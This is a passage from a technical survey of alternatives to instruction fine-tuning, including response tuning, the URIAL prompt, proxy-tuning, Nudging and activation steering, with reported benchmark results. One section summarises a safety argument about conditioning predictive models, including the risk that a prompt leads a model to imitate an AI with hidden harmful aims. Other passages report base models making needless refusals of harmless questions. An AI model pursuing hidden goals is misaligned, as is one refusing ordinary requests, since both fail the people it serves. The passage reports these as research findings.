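The rules, with the weights that Hewitt and colleagues give in their own summary of the work, are:

- The score of the end-of-answer token rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely, relative to the other tokens, as it was in the base model.
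- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. The left angle bracket, which is part of the chat template, gets −4, so its relative probability falls to about 2% of what it was. Words like "I" and "should" also get lower scores, because base models used them to begin needless refusals.
- Every token already used in the answer gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about 22%.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%, slightly higher than after training on mathematics problems. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

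The rules contain no facts and no information about the instruction, so any relevance in the answers comes from the base model. This is the study's clearest support for the hypothesis, but the answers are often mediocre. Hewitt and colleagues print three and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### What response tuning leaves out

The 43% win rate was also against a weak opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples with no preference training. That model was weak even at the time of the experiment, so nearly matching it is far from matching a modern assistant.

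*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports a similar experiment with four newer base models and three instruction datasets. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from response-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B. Against copies trained with instructions, the response-tuned versions had win rates of 37.6% and 40.0%, respectively.

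The main difference was in how precisely the models followed instructions. On InFoBench, which splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training with instructions and 69% after training on responses alone. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

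An and colleagues also mixed between 100 and 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses. The refusals explained why the assistant would not help, but the model never saw the dangerous requests that had prompted them. It still learned to refuse such requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses, although it needed more examples. It refused harmless requests about as often as those models did.

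Response tuning does not avoid the alignment tax. The base Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.9 over six benchmarks, compared with 56.2 for the version trained with instructions and 54.1 for the response-tuned version. An and colleagues present the method as a way to find out what base models can do, not as a replacement for instruction fine-tuning.

### A prompt instead of training

If a model already has the ability to follow instructions, a prompt might be enough to bring it out without changing the weights. This approach is called in-context alignment. The best-known prompt for it is URIAL, which Lin and colleagues wrote for their study. URIAL is 1,011 tokens long and has two parts.

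The first is a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the instructions for Llama-2's chat version. The second consists of three questions with model answers. One asks for common types of renewable energy, another asks the assistant to play a detective interrogating a suspect, and the third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open by engaging with the question, usually continue with a numbered list, and close with a short summary. The answer about the friend offers comfort and practical suggestions and explains the ethical problem, rather than curtly refusing.

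GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, and its chat version 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its chat version, 4.33 against 4.47, but it had averaged only 2.90 with a bare template without examples. These results are much better than what Ouyang and colleagues got from GPT-3 after an hour-long prompt search.

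The prompt also avoided some of the damage that critics attribute to fine-tuning. When asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, the prompted Mistral-7B correctly gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues still do not recommend URIAL for everything. They expect that coding, mathematics and agents, which act over many steps, may need training.

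### Where the prompt falls short

Most of the prompts in that test came from sets of everyday requests, and the base models were all from 2023. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had made available to them for research. These are some of the scores out of 10:

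| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
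| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt nearly matches fine-tuning on the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had used, but falls well behind on the other three. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score rose by only 0.1 with the prompt but by about 1.6 with fine-tuning. From the smaller Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, however, the score rose by a little over a point with either method.

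Much of the gap comes from the second turn, partly because the prompt's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

First-turn scores rose as the researchers added high-quality examples, then levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the best, then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the fine-tuned version.

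Some of URIAL's success also comes from the way the model chooses tokens. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most likely token, and added a penalty for repetition, much like the third rule of Hewitt and colleagues. With those settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Fine-tuned models did about equally well at every setting Zhao and colleagues tried, but base models without a prompt depended heavily on the temperature, and even prompted ones did badly when they could choose freely among unlikely tokens. The varied writing that West and Potts found in base models depends on that same freedom, so making a base model a reliable assistant may reduce its advantage in variety.

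Prompts with example answers but no questions worked almost as well as the full URIAL prompt, the same pattern as in response tuning. An and colleagues found this too. But when Zhao and colleagues paired each answer with the wrong question, scores fell sharply, in one case from 7.81 to 2.13. A base model does not need to see questions matched with answers, but it will imitate mismatched pairs if the prompt contains them.

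Prompting is still a reasonable choice when data is scarce. Zhao and colleagues compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral-7B, first-turn scores were nearly the same up to about 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. On the second turn, however, adding more single-turn examples improved the scores from fine-tuning and lowered those from prompting.

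### Base models of 2025 and 2026

Some newer base models need less help to follow instructions. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 base model breaks a task into coherent numbered steps, while the Llama-3 base model often repeats the prompt or keeps returning to generic definitions.

The most likely reason is the training data. Both *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) and *OctoThinker* (2025) say that instruction data is increasingly common in the earlier stages of training. The training data may also include other models' answers, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for base models like Llama and Mistral.

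Whether a base model was already trained on such data matters a good deal for the hypothesis, though hardly at all to someone who only wants an assistant without post-training. The OLMo results of Hewitt and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis than their Llama-2 results. But even OLMo was trained on plenty of questions with answers, because the web is full of them. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how questions and answers go together from sites such as Stack Exchange.

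Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3. For their main experiments they took each model as it stood after the first stage of pretraining, before the midtraining in which Olmo 3 received instruction data. They also replaced the vague word "superficial" with a quantity. The complexity of a task, given a model, is

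C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many and kept the best at each length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain examples on which the model trains before answering, and some contain extra weights. To save space, the model itself compresses the text. A token the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a less probable token takes more.

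On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a similarly short program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

Following exact instructions took longer programs. All the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval. Prompts worked best only at the shortest program lengths, while training on examples did better at middle lengths and adding weights did best at the longest. The adaptation is small by this measure, as the hypothesis predicts, but a prompt alone does not provide all of it.

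The measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it. This limit matters for anyone hoping to skip fine-tuning, because a short program may still take a lot of both to find.

### Mathematics and reasoning

Opponents of the hypothesis usually test it on reasoning, where a model cannot succeed just by sounding like an assistant. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples. They found that scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning rose as a power law as the data grew, and saw no sign that a thousand examples were enough.

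*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge more strictly, as knowledge a base model can show after only its output layer is trained. Training only that layer in Llama-2 could not recover the mathematical ability of its chat version. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

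Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to both kinds of criticism. Training only the output layer gave them programs that were neither short nor accurate, so the failure of that method does not rule out finding a short program another way. They also see no contradiction in scores that keep rising, because a short program can be enough to do a task well even when doing it perfectly takes a very long one.

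This defence works, but only for a weaker version of the hypothesis than many of its supporters claim. The same study compared base and post-trained checkpoints and found that post-training raised the best score any program reached. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training also meant that high scores needed much smaller programs. The base SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas increasing program size beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the post-trained models' scores. Developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

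*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by contrast, reports that prompts with examples and rough hints about content made base models' answers as similar to fine-tuned models' answers as those were to one another. The hints weaken the result, since whoever writes them has to know roughly what the answer should contain.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as drawing out abilities the base model gained in pretraining, but still regards post-training as essential. It calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training now changes how models behave as well as their style, as with the long written reasoning of recent models.

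An experiment with reinforcement learning fits that view. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes training base models directly with rewards for meeting constraints that a program can check. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way scored 88.2 on IFEval, compared with 92.2 for a version that had first gone through instruction fine-tuning and DPO. On the harder IFBench, the model trained directly from the base scored higher, at 54.1 against 44.6, perhaps because it used a template that encouraged reasoning. Instruction fine-tuning, the usual first step of post-training, was largely unnecessary for this task, although the model still had to be trained.

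There is much less evidence on longer tasks. The scored prompting tests by Lin, Zhao, An and their colleagues covered at most two turns, in MT-Bench, and none tested a base model as an agent.

### Training the prompt into the weights

A prompt takes up space in every request. Context distillation avoids this by training a model to behave as if the prompt were there. In the usual form, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes, the same model serves as both teacher and student. Only the teacher gets the prompt, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

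The older method trains the student on answers that the teacher has written. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out a mismatch in this. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and it has never practised that. In their version, which is a form of on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher, with the prompt in view, supplies its own probabilities for each token. The loss is the average over the answer's tokens of

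sum over possible tokens of p(student) × log(p(student) / p(teacher))

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that position is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Most of it comes from the first token, which has a much higher probability under the student than under the teacher. If their probabilities were the same, the loss would be zero.

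In one test, a prompt for medical questions raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 59.4% to 66.4%. After distillation, the model no longer needed the prompt and scored 71.0% with the older method and 76.3% with the new one. In Frozen Lake, a text game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, notes from earlier games raised a small Qwen3 model's success rate from 6.3% to 31.4%. Distilling the notes into the weights raised it to 38.3%.

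The models in these tests were already fine-tuned assistants, so the results do not show that the method can turn a base model into an assistant. Lin and colleagues do mention an earlier project that used the method for a similar purpose, distilling a prompt of 14 examples, about 7,000 tokens, as part of its training with human feedback.

Context distillation is a kind of fine-tuning that uses a prompt instead of hand-written answers. It supports the idea that a short text can specify much of an assistant's behaviour, but it loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. The side effects in Ye and colleagues' experiments were small. In the Frozen Lake experiment, the model's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 65.4 with the older method and to 66.7 with the new one.

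### Conditioning a predictor

Besides the arguments from cost and lost abilities, there is also a safety argument for prompting, which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) made in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text the world would produce. A prompt is then an observation, and the model predicts what would follow if that observation were real. To get useful work from the model, the user describes a situation in which capable and trustworthy people would have written the desired text.

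They considered this the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they thought training was more likely to produce a model that really pursues it than one that pursues a hidden goal of its own.

The main danger is that the model may predict text by the wrong author. If a prompt implies that the text comes from a future in which AI systems do most research, the best prediction may be what an AI would write, possibly one with harmful aims. The user also has limited control over what the model infers, because a prompt can only supply text, and putting "New York Times" at the top of a page does not establish that the newspaper published it.

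Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning, like prompting, as a way of conditioning a predictor, and they include reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Other critics of fine-tuning draw the line between prompting and training differently. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure, however, whether models trained with human feedback remain predictors.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea by proposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a prompt like URIAL does something similar to fine-tuning, but less thoroughly. In its summary of the research, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it will still hold as post-training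 becomes longer and more intensive.

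## Changing the model's behaviour while it runs

A developer can also change how the model generates text without changing its weights or the prompt. Some methods change the probabilities used to choose the next token. Activation steering acts earlier, changing the numbers that pass between the network's layers.

Researchers use these methods to try to turn a base model into an assistant, as instruction fine-tuning does, or to adjust an existing assistant, for instance to make its answers shorter. Only experiments on base models can show that a large model does not need fine-tuning of its own.

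### Borrowing the effect of fine-tuning from a small model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so adding 1 to a logit makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Fine-tuning a small model is much cheaper than fine-tuning a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's logits and apply the same change to a large base model. At each token, their rule is

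new logits = large base model's logits + small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits

Suppose there are two candidate words:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 1 | 3 |
| Small tuned model | 4 | 0 |
| Small untuned model | 1 | 2 |
| New logits | 4 | 1 |

Fine-tuning the small model raised the first word's logit by 3 and lowered the second word's by 2. Applying the same changes to the large model's logits raises the first word's probability from 12% to 95%. Where fine-tuning didn't change the small model's logits, the large model's prediction stays the same.

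Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had arrived at the same arithmetic from the theory of reinforcement learning. They call it emulated fine-tuning and write it in terms of probabilities:

new probability ∝ large base probability × (small tuned probability / small untuned probability)

Mitchell and colleagues start from the formula for the model that maximises a reward under a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from its base model. They reverse it to show that any fine-tuned model is the best solution for a reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model give a response. That reward can then be applied to a different base model. The theory concerns whole responses, but there are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities,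 so they apply the rule one token at a time, which makes it an approximation.

One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not always the right one. The large base model favours correct facts but doesn't always answer with a place. Combining the two models gives the correct city.

### How close proxy-tuning comes

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. These are some of the results, in percent:

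| Model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 81.3 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 53.9 |
| 70B base, proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues tested whether proxy-tuning could turn a base model into an assistant, and on open-ended instructions it nearly did. They report that it closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over five measures. It closed about half the gap in mathematics, while on TruthfulQA the proxy-tuned model outscored the chat model.

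The unprompted base model is also easy to improve on. The small chat model is a more useful comparison, since anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has it. Proxy-tuning scored 9 points higher than the small chat model in mathematics, closing less than a third of the gap between the small and large chat models.

The TruthfulQA result supports the view that fine-tuning makes a model lose some of its knowledge. The proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model. The share of informative answers differed by only one percentage point, so the proxy-tuned model did not get its advantage by declining to answer.

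Proxy-tuning also lets a developer set the strength of the change at run time, by multiplying the difference between the small models by a number. On TruthfulQA, truthfulness rose steadily as Liu and colleagues increased this number from 0.2 to 2. Informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes refusals more common.

The method worked less well when the small model had learned a specialised skill. A 7B model trained further on code solved 68.9% of the problems in one programming test, with ten attempts at each. Using it to steer the 70B base model raised the score only to 70.7%. A 70B model trained on code directly scored 89.2%, so steering missed most of the gain from training the large model.

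Proxy-tuning originally required all three models to share a vocabulary, so that their logits referred to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and its tuned version were used this way to steer the base Llama-3.1-8B. The steered model did better than either the base Llama model or the small tuned model alone.

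### What the small model cannot supply

Emulated fine-tuning also lets researchers vary model size separately for pretraining and fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues did this for three model families, using 256 everyday requests and 256 harder factual questions. Combining a large base model with the effect of small-scale fine-tuning gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. Combining a small base model with the effect of large-scale fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness.

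The first result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the facts came mostly from pretraining. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because if fine-tuning taught only a format, a small model should be able to learn that format about as well as a large one.

GPT-4 judged both qualities, and its judgements of accuracy were uncertain. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowd workers agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

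Mitchell and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their effects in different proportions. A developer could choose the balance at run time without training a new model for each setting. At the same level of harm, a 70B base model gave more helpful answers with the mixture than a 7B one did.

### Guidance only where the base model is unsure

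Proxy-tuning adjusts every token, although Lin and colleagues had found that fine-tuning changes relatively few of them. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that the base model's own probabilities help identify which tokens would change. When the base Llama-2-70B gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1, the chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 0.5, but they included over 80% of the positions where the two models clearly disagreed.

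Nudging uses this signal to combine a large base model with a guidance model, a small model that is already fine-tuned:

1. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The guidance model supplies the next word.
3. The base model continues from there.

The guidance model also controls where the answer ends. Each time it takes over, it generates a few tokens ahead, and if these include the end-of-answer token, the answer stops there.

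In one example, a girl eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than her, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The base Llama-2-70B added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With guidance, the answer began with an offer to solve the problem step by step, and the model then correctly added 1 + 2 + 3. The guidance model supplied about 10% of the text overall, mostly wording such as this opening, list numbers and transitions.

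These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Large base model and guidance model | Base model alone | Guidance model alone | Large tuned model | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

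Nudging turned these base models into usable assistants, about as good on average as their fine-tuned versions. However, the averages depend partly on one odd task, which asks which way up a coin lies after several people may have flipped it. The question says who flipped the coin, but the large tuned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Without this task, the tuned Llama-2-70B scores slightly higher than the nudged base model, at 58.6 against 57.9.

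Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with the URIAL prompt. The prompt did slightly better on everyday requests for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but Nudging did better on the benchmarks, by about 10 points for those two families and almost 25 for OLMo. OLMo refused many harmless questions when given the prompt. In a smaller comparison, Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points.

Nudging passes whole words between models, so the models do not need the same vocabulary. An old assistant can therefore guide a new base model. Guided by the 7B Llama-2 chat model, Gemma-2-27B scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% for the largest Llama-2 chat model and 85.4% for Gemma's own fine-tuned version.

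Using a larger base model improved the results a good deal, but using a larger guidance model hardly helped. Fei and colleagues take this as further evidence that fine-tuning adds little ability. They leave open whether Nudging can handle long documents or requests with many parts, and whether it can replace post-training meant to improve mathematics or coding.

### When guidance makes the answers worse

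Results with newer models are less favourable. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging with nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks. Some combinations of base and guidance models did much better than the base model alone, while others did worse. A Qwen guidance model lowered the scores of a Qwen base model on every benchmark, so choosing two models from the same family does not guarantee an improvement.

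Model combinations tended to score lower when the guidance model supplied more of the text. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks, and performance was usually poor when guidance made up more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that the two models often have trouble at the same points. If the guidance model supplies a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, the text becomes harder to continue sensibly. The base model's confidence then drops again, which brings in more guidance.

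Limiting the amount of guidance did not help. When the researchers rejected all guidance after it reached 15% of the text, GSM8K scores fell for all four combinations they tested, in one case from 0.67 to 0.58. Heavy intervention therefore looks more like a sign of poor guidance than the cause of bad answers. Developers can still use it as a warning, because they can measure it on a small sample before running a full evaluation.

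Their own method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities instead of always accepting the guidance model's word. It acts only where the base model's highest probability is below 0.4:

new probability = α × guidance probability + (1 − α) × base probability

The weight α is the guidance model's highest probability divided by the sum of the two models' highest probabilities. BlendIn adds a bonus of at most 0.1 if the base model also assigns a high probability to the guidance model's most likely token.

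Suppose the guidance model gives "plus" a probability of 0.40 and "minus" 0.35, while the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.35. If 0.40 and 0.35 are the two models' highest probabilities, α is 0.40 / 0.75 plus a bonus of 0.005, or about 0.54. The blended probabilities are then about 0.24 for "plus" and 0.35 for "minus". Nudging would have inserted "plus", but BlendIn chooses "minus", which has a fairly high probability under both models.

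Gan and colleagues report improvements over Nudging of up to 50%, but that figure comes from a 100-question sample on which the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15, a difference of five questions. On the full test sets, the gains were between 0 and 0.02, well within the margin of error. The smaller samples were also unreliable. On the safety test XSTest, one combination using Nudging scored 0.03 on the sample and 0.52 on the full set. The evidence for the warning about bad guidance is therefore stronger than the evidence for the remedy.

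The guided models still scored well below ordinary fine-tuned ones. On the GSM8K sample, the fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.87 and the best guided version scored 0.60. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.86 and 0.67. Zhao and colleagues had likewise found that prompting fell further behind fine-tuning on newer models. As post-training improved, its effects became harder to reproduce from outside the model.

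### Changing the probabilities of an assistant

The ratio used in emulated fine-tuning can also improve a model already trained on preferences. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) compares a model before and after DPO. At each step, the method keeps only the tokens to which the DPO model gives a reasonably high probability, then chooses the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor.

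This rule for choosing answers counteracts a side effect of the drift penalty. If the starting model strongly favours a poor answer, that answer can remain the most likely one after DPO, even though training made a better answer relatively more likely. Across six datasets and four models, the rule's answers beat the DPO model's usual answers in 60% to 99% of comparisons. The method still depends on preference training.

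Switching between a base model and its tuned version can also restore some of the variety that fine-tuning removes.

### Adding a vector to the internal state

Unlike proxy-tuning, which needs only a model's output scores, activation steering needs access to the inside of the network. A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer adds another vector to it. Activation steering adds one more during this process.

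Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, find a suitable vector by comparing pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, while the other asks for the same facts in JSON. The researchers run both through the model and record the vector for each prompt's last token at a chosen layer. Subtracting the first vector from the second removes much of what the prompts have in common. Averaging the differences over many pairs leaves a direction that represents the instruction "use JSON" and depends little on the topic of any one prompt.

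They then scale this direction to length 1, call it u, and add a multiple of it to the model's state at every token:

new state = old state + c × u

For format instructions, c is the amount that brings the state's component along u to its average for prompts containing the instruction. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the average difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). A state of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along u. If the average for prompts with the instruction is 7, c is 7 − 2 = 5, and the new state is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5), which has a component of 7.

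Stolfo and colleagues tested steering mainly on four models that were already assistants. When the prompt did not mention the required format, the models met it about 10% of the time by chance and about 30% with steering. The steering vector therefore carries information about the instruction, but a written instruction carried much more. With a written instruction in the prompt, the models succeeded 60% to 90% of the time, and adding steering clearly helped two of the four.

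Steering gave finer control over length. When asked for a film plot, one model wrote 324 words without steering, 81 words with a "be brief" vector at strength 20, and a single 23-word sentence at strength 40.

A steering vector made from prompts like "do not use the word *step*" unexpectedly made the word more likely, apparently because the prompts mentioned it. The researchers had to subtract a vector for including the word instead. In a few cases, steering also produced repetition or nonsense.

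### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. In its benchmark, a model must respond to an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the request gets no credit.

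Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer they steered. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Most steering methods did much worse, including the simple subtraction of averages.

Another weak method used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated them. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA scored below prompting on AxBench, so this result brings sparse autoencoders closer to prompting but still leaves them behind it.

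### Learning to steer from a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers an explanation for prompting's advantage. The researchers had a model write an answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the prompt and compared the internal states. The prompt changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering changes them equally strongly at every token, including those where no change is needed.

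They therefore let the strength depend on the state itself:

new state = old state + α × max(0, w · old state + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b determine how strongly to apply it at each token, and α sets the overall strength. Training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered states match those the prompt produces, or so that the model is more likely to write the prompted answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.

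AxBench scores, out of 2, show the effect of steering this way at every layer:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of averages, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Equal push at every token, all layers, trained to match the prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying push, all layers, trained to match the prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

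The new method beat prompting on both models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Uneven strength seems to be only part of the explanation, because an equal push at every token came close to the prompt or beat it when Heyman and Vandeputte trained it on the prompted states and applied it at every layer.

The results on format instructions were more mixed. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, using the version trained to reproduce the prompted answers:

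| Model | Stolfo and colleagues' vector | New method, all layers | Written instruction | Written instruction and new method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 29.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 71.9 | 85.7 | 93.1 |

Steering alone worked about as well as the written instruction on three models and less well on the fourth. Using both worked best on all four but made the output somewhat less coherent. Mistral-7B's coherence score, for example, fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

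All these models were already assistants before the experiment. The method also learns from answers in which the model followed a prompt, so it has little to learn from a base model that ignores instructions.

### Too much steering

Pushing a model to follow an instruction can make it worse at the task itself. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, show this with school mathematics problems that require a particular answer format. An earlier method, which increases the influence of the instruction's tokens on the rest of the text, raised the rate of correct formatting from 79% to 99% but lowered the rate of correct solutions from 83% to 38%.

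One method checks each steered token against the unsteered model and accepts it only if that model gave the token at least a set fraction of the probability it gave its top token. For example, if the fraction were 0.5 and the top token had a probability of 0.6, the steered token would need at least 0.3. If a token fails, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the unsteered prediction.

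Kang and Kim's method kept formatting at 99% and raised correct solutions to 87%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt achieved almost the same results on this test, but the method did better on IFEval, fulfilling every instruction in 78.8% of prompts compared with 74.8% for examples. The model was already an assistant and fulfilled every instruction in 73.5% of prompts with neither the method nor examples.

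### Steering base models

There is much less evidence about steering base models. Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and added them to the base versions, which then followed the format instructions more often. For the 2B model, vectors from the tuned version worked better than vectors from the base version, which suggests that fine-tuning gives the model a clearer internal representation of an instruction.

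An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, control base models without a tuned helper model. They count words to find which are typical of, say, easy or difficult texts, then raise the logits of those words when the model already assigns them a reasonable probability. When the base Llama-3.1-8B rewrote texts for a given reading level, a judge model classified 85% of the results as the intended level, compared with 37% when the researchers only asked for that level in the prompt. Prompting was a weak baseline here, because base models often do not follow such requests.

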